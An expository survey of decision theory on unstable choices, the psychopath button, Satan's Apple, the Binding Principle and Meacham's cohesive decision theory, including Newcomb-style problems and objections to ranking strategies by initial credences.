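After heads, everyone picks Up. After tails, an evidential Chooser reasons that Demon will have foreseen her pick, so Up will make him guess at random, for an average of 34, and Down will make him guess tails, which gets her 44. So she picks Down. Demon can now infer the coin toss from the pick he foresees, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. A Chooser who always picks Up averages 127, because Demon has to guess at random.

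Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends always picking Up. Every Chooser has the same beliefs when the coin lands tails, so an evidential theorist can't object that the players faced different evidence. Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow is right, because if the 400 were less than 60, the evidential Chooser would do better on average, even though that payoff is available only after heads and doesn't affect either Chooser's reasoning after tails. He takes this to show that the argument from riches can't decide between theories on which only what lies ahead matters. He leaves open whether proponents of other kinds of theory may use it.

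The example is awkward for Arntzenius too. Weatherson counts him among the causal theorists who would pick Down after tails, because of his positive theory's rule for choosing between two stable options. An agent who followed this theory would average 42.

### The psychopath button

That positive theory is a response to a problem for causal decision theory that Andy Egan made famous in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). Paul can push a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live in one with them than die. He also thinks hardly anyone except a psychopath would push such a button.

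Arntzenius's calculation sets the value of pushing at 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, with 0 for leaving the button alone. Paul is 90% confident that he is a psychopath if he pushes, and certain that he isn't if he refrains. Pushing doesn't *make* him a psychopath, so a causal agent weighs the outcomes by his plain credence that he is one. That credence depends on how likely he thinks he is to push. If x is his credence in pushing, his credence in being a psychopath is 0.9x, and

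U(push) = 0.9x · (−100) + (1 − 0.9x) · 10 = 10 − 99x

| Credence in pushing | Credence in being a psychopath | Utility of pushing | Utility of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10/99 | 1/11 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9/10 | −89 | 0 |

Suppose Paul has barely considered pushing the button and has a credence of 1% that he will. He values pushing at about 9, so he decides to push. That decision is strong evidence that he is a psychopath, so he now values pushing at −89 and wants to stop. If he then resolves not to push, he becomes sure that he is sane and wants to push. He knows in advance that he will want to reverse whichever decision he makes.

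Philosophers call an act *ratifiable* if it still looks best to someone who has decided on it. Paul has no ratifiable act. Gibbard and Harper described a similar case in 1978, in which a man must spend the next day in Damascus or Aleppo while Death, an excellent predictor, waits for him in one of them. Whichever city he decides on, he will expect Death to be there and wish he had picked the other. Gibbard and Harper attributed the instability to the strangeness of the case and saw no fault in the theory.

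Egan thought it obvious that Paul should not push the button, and he counted causal decision theory's advice to push as a counterexample to the theory. Arntzenius, as Meacham reports, allowed that a causal theorist can reasonably reject Egan's intuition about the case. His own complaint was that Paul can foresee regretting whatever he decides.

### Deliberation that ends in equilibrium

One traditional remedy is to let the agent randomise. A *mixed act* assigns probabilities to the ordinary, or pure, acts and lets chance pick one, as when the man in the desert tosses a coin to choose a city. Meacham objects that this changes the decision problem. The man originally had two options and faced almost certain death, but with a coin whose result Death can't foresee, he has many more options and an even chance of survival. Most people also lack a suitable randomising device. Arntzenius shared these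 doubts about mixed acts.

His own proposal, *deliberational decision theory*, therefore adds no options. He takes decision theory to be about which credences an agent ought to have in her own acts by the end of deliberation, not about which acts are rational. He describes the proposal as little more than an exposition of work by Brian Skyrms, who had modelled deliberation as a step-by-step process.

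At each step the agent computes the causal utility of every act from her present credences. She also computes the utility of the *status quo*, which is the average of those utilities weighted by her credence in each act. She then raises her credence only in acts that are better than the status quo, and adjusts her beliefs about the world to match. One such rule, which Skyrms adapted from John Nash's work on games, is

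new Cr(A) = [Cr(A) + G(A)] / [1 + Σ G(B)]

where G(A) is the amount by which A beats the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all the acts. She stops when no act beats the status quo, and her credences are then in equilibrium.

An equilibrium must exist for Paul because the utility of pushing falls continuously from 10 to −89 as his credence in pushing rises from 0 to 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere. Solving 10 − 99x = 0 gives a credence of 10/99, about 10%, in pushing and 1/11 in being a psychopath. The paper prints 10/110 and 9/110 instead, but at those credences pushing is still worth 1, so deliberation would continue. It also gives the utility of pushing, once Paul has decided to push, as −80, but the stated utilities yield −89. Neither error affects the argument.

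With more than two acts, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The updating rule turns each assignment of credences over the acts into another. If small changes in the agent's credences about her acts make only small changes in her beliefs about the world, the rule is continuous, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees an assignment that the rule leaves unchanged. If some act still beat the status quo there, the denominator would exceed 1, and the agent's credence in any act without a gain would shrink unless it was already 0. For nothing to change, every act with positive credence would need a gain. But those acts can't all be better than their own average, so no act beats the status quo at a fixed point. Arntzenius applies the same reasoning to several agents at once and arrives at the equilibria of game theory.

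The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but the agent may fail to reach it. If Paul starts with a credence of 1/2 in pushing and applies Nash's rule to the utilities as they stand, his credence moves to about 2%, then 88%, then 1%, and keeps swinging. It settles at 10/99 only if he takes smaller steps, for example by dividing every gain by 1,000.

In Newcomb's problem the theory gives the ordinary causal verdict, which is to take both boxes. If x is Mary's credence that she will take one box, the opaque box is full with credence 0.1 + 0.8x. One box is then worth 1 + 8x and both are worth 2 + 8x. Taking both beats the status quo unless x is 0, so the only equilibrium is to be certain of taking both. The desire to avoid regret therefore doesn't support taking one box, since both boxes are better by $1 whatever she comes to believe. Arntzenius is firmer about the version with transparent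 boxes, where he calls someone who can see the million and the thousand and takes only the million "insane", however rich such people become. He would have Mary adjust her earlier evaluation to match what she will think later, whereas an updateless agent chooses its later act by its earlier evaluation.

Some problems have several equilibria. In Weatherson's abstract example, Up is best if the agents are certain to choose Up, and Down is best if they are certain to choose Down. Weatherson reads Arntzenius as preferring whichever of the two is worth more to an agent who has settled on it. Surprisingly, under that rule a baseball bettor who hears that she will win should back the Red Sox, as the evidential agent does, if she takes into account that the announcement links the result of the game to her own bet. If she is sure of backing the Yankees, she is sure they will win, and the bet is worth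 $1. By the same reasoning, if she is sure of backing the Red Sox, that bet is worth $2. Both choices are stable, but the second is worth more. If she hears that she will lose, neither bet is stable, and her credence in backing the Yankees should settle at 1/3, where both bets are worth $0. The agent who earns $7 in Arntzenius's argument against the evidential theory therefore does not deliberate in the way he goes on to recommend.

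### Joyce and Plommer on regret

In *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), James Joyce agreed about where deliberation should end but disagreed about why. Plommer presents Joyce's argument as one about consistent belief. Suppose Paul's credences make pushing strictly better than refraining, but he still thinks he might refrain. This is inconsistent if he also knows his own utilities and believes that he always picks an act with the highest one. When neither act is ratifiable, the inconsistency disappears only if both acts have the same utility, which is the case at 10/99. Joyce argued that standard causal decision theory already requires Paul to get there, because he can get the information without giving anything up and should use it before acting.

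On this account, the advice to push was based on unfinished deliberation, and regret plays no part in the correction. Once Paul has reached equilibrium, pushing and refraining are equally good and he may do either. He will still wish he had done the other, but Joyce denies that this makes the choice irrational. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, lists Arntzenius and Joyce together as champions of the dynamic approach to unstable decisions. That grouping is right about their treatment of credences, but Joyce leaves out Arntzenius's norm against foreseeable regret.

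Plommer's objection is that the equilibrium doesn't eliminate regret even on its own terms. His clearest example is a game show with two closed boxes. The host has put $100 in whichever box he foresaw that the contestant would leave, and he is never wrong. Box A comes with a $10 bonus. If p is her credence that she will take box A, the utilities are

U(A) = 100(1 − p) + 10

U(B) = 100p

These are equal at p = 11/20, where each box is worth $55. Under deliberational theory, she stops there, assuming that the status quo is worth the average of the two, which is also $55.

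But the contestant is certain that she won't get the $100, because the host has foreseen where she will end up. If she goes through with the mixed decision, she has an 11/20 chance of getting the $10 bonus and otherwise gets nothing, so the decision is worth $5.50. Taking either box for certain looks $49.50 better to her. The average gives the wrong answer because how the box is picked isn't independent of where the money is. Plommer compares this to betting on whether a pet is a cat or a dog, when each is equally likely, after agreeing to bet on "dog" if its brother is a cat and "cat" if its brother is a dog. Either bet alone would be fair, but the agreement guarantees a loss.

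The same thing happens with the button. On Arntzenius's figures, Paul at equilibrium has a credence of 1/11 that he will push and die, and 1/99 that he will push and survive. The mixed decision is therefore worth about −9, and both pure acts are worth 0. With Plommer's slightly different credences, 0.95 and 0.05, the mixed decision is worth about −4.3.

He also proves that no other mixture would help. Let A and B be two unratifiable acts, and write U(A | B) for the utility of A to an agent who has decided on B. If the agent mixes them with probabilities p and 1 − p, and her credences about the world given each pure act don't depend on the mixture, then

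U(mixture) = p · U(A | A) + (1 − p) · U(B | B)

U(A, given the mixture) = p · U(A | A) + (1 − p) · U(A | B)

The second exceeds the first by (1 − p) · [U(A | B) − U(B | B)]. This difference is positive whenever p is below 1, because B is unratifiable, meaning that an agent who has decided on B prefers A. She would rather do A for certain, and by the same argument she would rather do B for certain.

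Plommer grants that mixed decisions work against a predictor who can foresee the agent's probabilities but not which act will result. If the host knows only that the contestant has set p at 11/20, and places the money at random in response, the contestant has no reason to revise her decision. Plommer argues that Paul's case is different, because pushing is by stipulation strong evidence that Paul is a psychopath. If the fall of a die could reveal nothing about his mental health, as one might think, his credence that he is a psychopath would be the same whether or not the die led him to push.

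How much this damages Arntzenius's theory depends on which part of it one wants to keep. Plommer accepts the equilibrium credences on Joyce's grounds, and notes that this vindicates the theory if decision theory is only about credences in one's acts, as Arntzenius officially held. It doesn't vindicate Piaf's maxim, because when the agent would regret every available decision, pure or mixed, rationality can't require her to avoid regret, since nobody can be required to do the impossible.

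Paul still has to do something, and Plommer sees two ways he could. The first is to keep his equilibrium credences until he has irrevocably acted. But if he notices his hand moving towards the button, he will surely become more confident that he is about to push it, and any increase in confidence is enough to make him want to stop. The second is to be resolute and carry out his decision even though he has come to see it as the worse option. Plommer finds this uncomfortable and asks why anyone would do it.

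## Meacham: choosing the act one would have committed to

Meacham has a rule under which it can be rational to carry out a decision after coming to think it the worse option, something Plommer saw no good reason for Paul to do. He developed the rule while attacking an argument defending standard decision theory that Arntzenius had helped to formulate. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) described people who are ruined by a series of choices that are each perfectly rational. They blamed the ruin on these people's inability to bind themselves, not on the theory that guided them.

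### Satan's Apple

In their best-known case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces by repeatedly halving what is left. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so after two minutes he has offered her every piece. Eve likes apples, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden of Eden. Meacham added numbers to the story. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, so the first is worth 1/2 and the second 1/4, and leaving the Garden is worth −10.

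| What Eve takes | Value of the apple | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first 10 pieces | 1,023/1,024 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| The first 100 pieces | just under 1 | 0 | just under 1 |
| Every piece | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. If she is going to accept infinitely many other pieces, she will have to leave whether or not she takes the first. If she is going to accept only finitely many others, taking the first won't make her leave. Either way, the first piece gives her an extra 1/2, so she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. Causal and evidential decision theory both give this advice, provided that Eve regards her choices as causally and evidentially independent.

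Part of the trouble comes from infinity. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if Eve had to make her whole selection at once, the reasons for taking each piece would not oblige her to take every piece. They compare her to someone dressing for a party whose green trousers improve any outfit. If there are finitely many outfits, one is best, and it must include the green trousers, since adding them would improve any outfit without them. Eve has no best selection, because one more piece improves any finite selection. She can only take some large finite number of pieces. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the phenomenon discontinuity at infinity. As the finite selections grow, their values approach 1, but the infinite selection at the end of the series is worth −9.

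When the offers come one at a time, announcing that she will stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve if she remains free to reconsider, because the next piece will still be worth having. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden.

To make this conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should accept piece 37, and the other advisers should reason likewise. An adviser who followed evidential decision theory and thought the others were similar to him might refuse his piece, because his refusal would be evidence that they would refuse theirs. As causal decision theorists, Arntzenius and colleagues reject that reasoning. They also argue that people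 make decisions one at a time, so rationality demands nothing of a sequence of choices beyond each choice being rational.

Eve would be safe if she could irrevocably commit at the start to taking, say, only the first hundred pieces. The commitment would have to be extremely secure. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later offer, independently of the others, she would give in infinitely many times with probability 1.

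Meacham generalized the moral of the story into a rule he calls the *Binding Principle*: a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues had not put it that way, but confirmed to Meacham that this was their view.

Elga noticed that the principle needs an exception. A theory could tell agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. Its terrible advice would go only to agents who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the theory for that reason. Meacham suggests restricting the principle to theories of the *standard form*, whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts.

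### Binding as a set of extra options

Being able to bind oneself could mean having enough willpower to always carry out one's plans. But this would not help someone who follows standard decision theory. If she plans to do what the theory recommends at each step, she does what she would have done anyway, and if she carries out any other plan, she is no longer following the theory.

The Binding Principle therefore needs a different idea, that of an agent with extra options. Meacham defines it in four steps:

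- A *decision problem* consists of an agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts.
- A *comprehensive strategy* is a function that assigns to every decision problem one of its available acts.
- A *decision tree* is a branching diagram with a decision problem at each choice point and one branch for each available act.
- A *binding tree* is what results from taking a decision tree and adding to every choice point one extra act for each comprehensive strategy. The extra act leads straight to the outcome that the agent would have reached by following that strategy from there.

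At Satan's first offer, an ordinary Eve can accept or decline. In the binding tree, she can also choose "the first hundred pieces and no more" and go directly to a total of just under 1. The $10,000 device in the transparent-box problem was a single binding act like this one. In a binding tree, the agent can choose any such act for free at every choice point. Meacham also allows weaker binding acts, which fix what the agent will do in some situations and leave the rest open.

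### What else the principle would excuse

Under the Binding Principle, evidential decision theory's losses in the transparent-box problem and the Yankees bets would also not count against it. The principle would also block Reed Richter's objection to causal decision theory. In Richter's version of the Damascus story, the man trying to avoid Death is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. He is tired, thirsty and hungry. He can reach either city in an hour, and nightfall is five hours away. If he is still in the desert by then, jackals will eat him, which is a worse death than he would meet in the city.

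If he follows causal decision theory, he sets out for one of the cities, say Damascus. As he walks, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death is there, so he turns back. The same thing happens on the way to Aleppo. He goes back and forth for about four hours, until he has just enough time left to reach the nearer city. Meacham does not find instability alone very troubling, because in the original story the man still goes to one city or the other. In Richter's version, however, he wastes four miserable hours even though he can foresee that he will.

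It isn't obvious that his confidence should rise with each step, since he may know that he is going to turn back. But if it doesn't rise, he has no reason to turn back, so he will reach Damascus, and his confidence should have risen after all. Meacham avoids the puzzle by supposing that after every step the man may stumble further in a random direction. Each step towards Damascus then makes him more likely to end up there. If the man could bind himself, he would commit to one of the cities and be there within the hour.

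The principle is also relevant to whether a decision theory would recommend itself. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem. Meacham calls a theory *self-recommending* for an agent if the strategies that describe how its followers act are among those it ranks highest, given the agent's credences and utilities.

No theory should have to pass this test for every agent. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget it before she can bet, would do better by always betting on heads than by following any sensible theory. Someone who cares about others' happiness, but expects to care only about money later, would prefer her later self to ignore its own desires. An alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar would do best by going there and not drinking, but she expects to drink if she goes. Meacham sets such cases aside by considering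 only agents who expect to update correctly, keep their present utilities and stick to their decision theory.

Both standard theories still fail the test. In the transparent-box problem, evidential decision theory ranks "take one box whatever is there" far above the strategy its followers carry out. In Satan's Apple, causal decision theory ranks taking the first hundred pieces above taking them all, but its followers take them all. Both theories would pass if the agents could bind themselves. Kollin connects the test with whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep the one it has. Kollin has also considered extending the test to sophisticated and resolute choice.

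These failures don't require infinitely many choices. Schwarz found that under some forms of causal decision theory, when an agent chooses between whole plans, the rational choice can be a plan that is not rational to carry out. In these cases the agent makes only a few choices and learns nothing relevant about the world between them.

### Why Meacham rejects the excuse

Meacham compares the Binding Principle with a similar defence of causal decision theory. Decisions like the man's in the desert tend to become stable if he can randomise, so one might say that bad results don't count against a theory when they arise only for agents who can't. Meacham finds this implausible, since randomising gives the man a different problem. Being able to randomise would help him, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice because an omniscient agent would have avoided the trouble.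 The same objection applies to saying that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself.

Meacham does accept the weaker principle that it would be unfair to blame a particular decision rule for a bad result if *no* rule could avoid that result without binding. This protects the standard theories only if no other rule does better for agents who can't bind themselves, and Meacham offers his own rule as proof that one does.

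Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also rejects the excuse that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself. Every step on Eve's way to disaster is the most effective act available to her. Greene argues that anyone who thinks rationality is about the effectiveness of single acts should accept the disaster and not blame something else. Greene considers the excuse as wrong as the claim that the predictor in Newcomb's problem punishes people for being rational.

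DiGiovanni still defends the excuse in *Against dynamic consistency*, applying it to the transparent boxes. On this view, the agent who has looked inside is certain of the contents and can't make the million any more likely, so any blame belongs to the earlier self's inability to bind the later one. DiGiovanni adds that a policy of taking one box maximises money only when judged by the credences the agent had before looking. Meacham can accept that, but he denies that the agent's current credences are the only ones by which to assess its choice, and his rule uses different ones.

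### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule recommends the act that the agent would have wanted to bind herself to. It ranks comprehensive strategies by their *cohesive expected utility*:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

CS is the proposition that the agent follows a certain comprehensive strategy. The sum runs over possible worlds w, which are complete ways things might turn out. The functions ic and iu give the agent's initial credences and initial utilities, respectively. The colon is a placeholder, like the phrase "S if A" in the ordinary formula for expected utility, and there are two main ways to fill it in.

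In the evidential version, ic(w : CS) is the initial credence in w conditional on the strategy. In the causal version, it is the initial credence in w *imaged* on the strategy. Imaging moves the credence in each world where the agent doesn't follow the strategy to the world that would have come about if she had. Whatever the strategy can't influence therefore keeps its initial probability.

The agent finds a strategy with the highest score and performs the act that this strategy assigns to her present decision problem. Meacham called this approach "committal" in a May 2009 draft and *cohesive decision theory* in the published paper.

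The man in the desert no longer dithers. He keeps changing his mind about where Death will be as he walks, but his strategies are ranked by his initial credences, which stay the same. Going directly to either city gives him the same chance of escaping Death as wandering for four hours and then going there, and it spares him the thirst.

Eve, however, has no best strategy. When no option is best but the values have an upper limit, Meacham permits any option within some tiny margin of that limit. Suppose the margin is 1/1,000. Eve's limit is 1, and taking the first ten pieces falls short of it by 1/1,024, so she may stop there and keep the Garden. But she may also plan to take the first twenty pieces, or the first million. At every offer, accepting is part of some permitted strategy, so if she keeps changing strategies she can take every piece without ever breaking the rule.

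Meacham acknowledges that his rule permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it, whereas some other theories require her to stop if she has already planned to. Permission is enough for his argument, since standard decision theory requires her to take every piece.

### The transparent boxes

In the transparent-box problem, two decision problems matter, one for an agent who sees the million and one for an agent who sees an empty box. Here are the four ways of responding to them, scored by the evidential version with a predictor who is 99% reliable:

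| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Cohesive expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $10,990 |
| Take both | Take one | Excluded from the game |

The first two scores equal the evidential values of one-boxing and two-boxing in the original Newcomb's problem.

The third response is peculiar because it would make either prediction come true. If the box is full, someone who responds this way takes only that box, and if it is empty, she takes both. Meacham supposes that the predictor leaves the box empty for such people. If the predictor does so 99% of the time, they average 0.99 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,000,000 = $10,990.

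*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a different figure, $990,010, for an agent who has committed to taking one box if it is full. That figure fits a predictor who fills the box whenever she expects the agent to take only the full box on seeing it. The agent then gets the million 99% of the time and $1,000 otherwise, which averages $10 more than always taking one box. So what the agent should do with an empty box depends on what the predictor responds to. With a full box, taking only that box is better in both versions of the game.

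An agent who follows the evidential version therefore sees $1,001,000 in the two boxes but takes only the $1,000,000. With Meacham's predictor, about one such agent in a hundred finds an empty box, takes only that box and gets nothing, though she could have had $1,000. Meacham lists this recommendation to take one box among the counterintuitive consequences of his own theory.

This result depends on the initial credences. Suppose an agent compared whole strategies using the credences she has after seeing the million. Every strategy that takes only the full box would be worth $1,000,000 to her, and every strategy that takes both boxes would be worth $1,001,000. She would take both, just as if she had compared single acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes the general point that to act as one would ideally have committed to act, one has to choose a decision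 rule instead of a single decision, and evaluate that rule without conditioning on one's observations.

### Evidence and willpower

Like an updateless agent, a cohesive agent can still act on what she learns. Her current credences are part of her decision problem, so a comprehensive strategy can assign different acts to different credences. She uses her initial credences to select a strategy and her current credences to determine which act it assigns now.

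Cohesive decision theory also requires no willpower, foresight or earlier resolution. This distinguishes it from three older proposals that Meacham considers similar in spirit. Michael Bratman's proposal concerns when it is rational for an agent to keep the intentions she has actually formed. McClennen's resolute choice also starts from a resolution the agent has actually made. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he justifies it by arguing that a good plan can be defended both when the agent makes it and when she carries it out, because coordinating her choices over time saves resources that she values at both times.

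Greene compares McClennen's resolution to dropping an anchor at a particular moment. When the agent later has to choose, she does what was best as judged from that moment. But someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of her has no earlier resolution to follow, so under McClennen's theory she takes both boxes.

David Gauthier originally proposed the less demanding rule that an agent should follow a plan if doing so would have maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Greene objects that Gauthier didn't specify the earlier time, and that in Newcomb's problem the answer depends on whether that time is before or after the prediction. Gauthier later held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than she would have been had she never adopted it.

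Under Meacham's rule, the agent chooses the act she would have committed to, judging by her initial credences. She need not have actually committed to anything, and she can first consider the question when the boxes are in front of her. Greene counts this as an improvement over McClennen, because a theory that requires a real commitment fails whenever the agent has had no warning.

Meacham also acknowledges a drawback of the rule's indifference to willpower, which is that it scores each strategy as if the agent were certain to follow it. Suppose the alcoholic values an evening at the bar without drinking at 5, an evening of drinking at −20, and an evening at home at 0. Her best strategy is "Go to the bar and don't drink", so cohesive decision theory recommends going to the bar. But if she thinks it 90% likely that she will drink once she gets there, the expected value of going is 0.1 · 5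 + 0.9 · (−20) = −17.5, and standard decision theory recommends staying at home. The cohesive agent here resembles the naïve planner, who sets out on the best path without asking whether she will stay on it.

### Which credences count as initial

Meacham's first formula depends on information outside the standard form. Two people with the same current beliefs, desires and options may have to act differently because they started out with different credences or utilities. He therefore gives a second formula that uses only the agent's current attitudes:

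CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(icᵢ) · [ Σ icᵢ(w : CS) · u(w) ]

Here u gives her current utilities and cr her current credences. Each icᵢ is a credence function that she might have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that she did. The inner sum scores the strategy using one of these functions, and the outer sum averages the scores over all of them.

Nesov's coin game shows how the averaging works. Suppose the agent has seen tails and can't remember what she originally thought of the coin. She may have started with a credence of 1/2 in heads, in which case the strategy of paying scores $4,950, or with a credence of 0, in which case it scores −$100. If q is her current credence that she started with a credence of 0, paying scores (1 − q) · 4,950 − 100q on the evidential version, so she should pay unless q is above about 98%.

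The change in utilities matters too. In the earlier example, a person starts out caring about happiness and comes to care only about money. She should go on promoting happiness under the first formula, because it uses her initial utilities. Under the second, she should pursue money, while still ranking strategies by the credences she had before getting her evidence.

The second formula strengthens Meacham's argument against the Binding Principle. A defender of the standard theories might object that the first formula relies on information those theories don't use. The second formula needs no such information, and agents who follow it still avoid disaster in cases like Eve's. It also fits Meacham's test of self-recommendation. He defined that test only for theories of the standard form, so he warns that his claim to have found appropriately self-recommending rules needs some caution.

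Both formulas leave open what an agent's initial credences are. Meacham considers three readings:

- They could be the first credences that the agent actually had. He finds this reading uncomfortable, because it seems arbitrary to privilege her first credences over, say, her last.
- They could be *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Objective Bayesians think that everyone should have the same ur-priors, and subjective Bayesians allow them to differ. Meacham finds this reading more attractive.
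- They could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, as Dennis Whitcomb suggested. Cohesive decision theory would then judge an agent's choices from the standpoint of an ideal observer.

The choice of reading can change what the agent should do. Suppose her very first credences made her certain that the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is empty. The evidential version then scores taking one box at $0 and taking both at $1,000, so she takes both. Ur-priors exclude such certainty because they contain no evidence about the boxes.

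Meacham denies that the argument from riches has any force against this agent, because she never expects that taking one box would make her rich. If she knows that the prediction came from a process with a 99.9% chance of being right, her certainty also conflicts with that chance, and people whose credences conflict with known chances can expect to do badly.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett accepts that Meacham has said what initial credences might be, but objects that he says little about why a rational agent should use them.

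### When the prediction comes first

Meacham concludes that his rules escape the argument from riches, which is largely right for the evidential version. The strategy of taking one box is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, no matter when she made her prediction, so the agent takes one box and usually gets the million.

The causal version's recommendation depends on when the agent's initial credences date from. If they date from before the prediction, her strategy can still influence what the predictor does. The scores are then $990,000 and $11,000 again, so she takes one box, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent.

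Meacham describes a case in which the predictor acted before the agent was born. Nothing the agent does, including following a comprehensive strategy, can influence the prediction. Imaging on a strategy therefore leaves the probability that the opaque box is full unchanged, so taking both boxes scores $1,000 more than taking one, as in ordinary causal decision theory. Followers of the causal version take both, and they can see that one-boxers end up far richer.

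Meacham's general claim therefore doesn't fit the causal version of his theory. By his own argument, binding would not help a causal decision theorist in this game, and cohesive decision theory only tells her to do what she would have bound herself to do. Meacham attributes the one-box recommendation in the transparent case specifically to the evidential versions of his rules, but he doesn't add the same qualification when he says the rules escape the argument from riches.

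Ur-priors complicate the causal version further. Greene imagines that the prediction takes place at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent with no evidence doesn't know the date, so she has to ask how likely it is that she is located before that moment. Let q be that probability, and suppose the predictor is nearly perfect. If the prediction is still to come, a strategy of taking one box gains her $999,000 compared with taking both. If it is already past, the strategy costs her $1,000. Taking one box therefore scores higher when

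q · 999,000 > (1 − q) · 1,000

which means when q is above 0.001. If the transparent box held $500,000 instead of $1,000, q would have to be above 1/2. Greene doubts that anyone can say what probability an agent without evidence should give to being located before a particular date. And when every possible location of the agent comes after the prediction, as it does if she was born later, q is 0 and she takes both boxes.

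One could avoid all this by adopting the evidential version, but Greene and Barnett both prefer a causal reading because of cases like the smoking gene. If people with the gene are more likely to follow a strategy of smoking, the evidential version treats following that strategy as evidence that one will get cancer, and so advises against smoking even though smoking is harmless in this case. This objection stands if the gene affects which strategy people follow. But if the gene only produces a desire to smoke, and doesn't affect how people respond to that desire, then following the strategy "smoke if you want to" is no evidence of having the gene, and the evidential version can recommend it.

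Greene responds differently to predictions made before birth, arguing that a decision theory can't affect the payoff if the prediction was made before the agent could have adopted that theory. In Greene's view, such a game tests whatever process produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. This response would defend the causal version by setting the case aside, as the Binding Principle did with Eve's. But Greene excludes cases because no choice of theory could have helped, whereas Eve would have done better with a different theory.

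Barnett uses a different causal model for the same case. In his policy-based causal decision theory, the agent's policy is a physical feature of the agent, such as a program's source code, that causes both the prediction and the act. The agent evaluates a policy by supposing that this earlier feature had been different and working out what would have followed. In Newcomb's problem, a policy of taking one box then leads to a full opaque box even though the prediction is in the past, so the agent takes one box on causal grounds.

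## Should an agent act on probabilities it no longer holds?

Meacham's rule ranks strategies by credences that the agent has usually given up by the time she acts. Meacham reports that several people objected that an agent should choose acts that seem reasonable by her current credences, whatever seemed reasonable by her initial ones. The same objection applies to updateless decision theory.

### Meacham's reply

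One version of the objection, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), is easy to answer. The essay is about the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, has since tasted both, and prefers hummus. If she maximised expected utility by her prior, it seems she would have to eat the avocado. Demski replied in the comments that the plan "eat whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected utility by that same prior. Suppose she was 60% confident that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Always eating avocado then has an expected utility of 0.6, while eating whichever she turns out to like has an expected utility of 1.

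Critics usually want the agent to use her current credences to weigh the outcomes, as well as to determine which part of the plan applies. Meacham considers two things they might mean.

The critic might be asking why an agent should do what is reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. Meacham replies that this depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximising expected utility in the standard way, the critic has assumed the theory in dispute. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is doing what is reasonable by her current credences, since the best strategy takes them into account. The critic might instead be asking why anyone should believe cohesive decision theory. Meacham answers that a decision rule is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice, and that his does so in several cases where the standard theories don't.

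The first reply doesn't fully answer the critic, who can start from a much weaker assumption than standard decision theory. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the one that brings the most. The principle doesn't cover choices under uncertainty, and both evidential and causal theorists accept it. The evidential version of Meacham's rule violates it whenever an agent can see that $1,001,000 is available and takes only $1,000,000. People who favour taking one transparent box will reject the principle, but it is appealing in its own right, as is Arntzenius's advice to defer to a better-informed friend.

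The second reply is fair, but it means that every case in which the rule's advice looks wrong counts against the rule. Meacham accepts this and names two such cases.

### The empty box and the drinker

In the transparent-box problem, the evidential version has the agent take only the large box even when she can see that it is empty. Before the game, her willingness to do this costs her $10 on average. Planning to make an exception for an empty box would cost her $979,010 on average, because of how Meacham's predictor treats people who would make that exception. Both figures are averages from before the game, so they don't help an agent who already sees that the box is empty.

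Meacham's other case is the alcoholic who expects to drink if she goes to the bar. On the earlier figures, she should go under standard decision theory only if her chance of drinking is below 20%, but under cohesive decision theory she should go even if it is 99%.

This problem comes from ranking plans as if the agent were certain to carry them out, not from using old credences. Suppose she has always been 90% sure that she would drink, so her initial and current credences agree. Cohesive decision theory still recommends going to the bar, and so would a rule that ranked whole plans by current credences.

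Ethicists discuss a similar case, that of Professor Procrastinate. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes him as predicting that he will not write a review that he has strong reason to write. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether people like him should agree to write the review in the first place, and Meacham's rule implies that they should.

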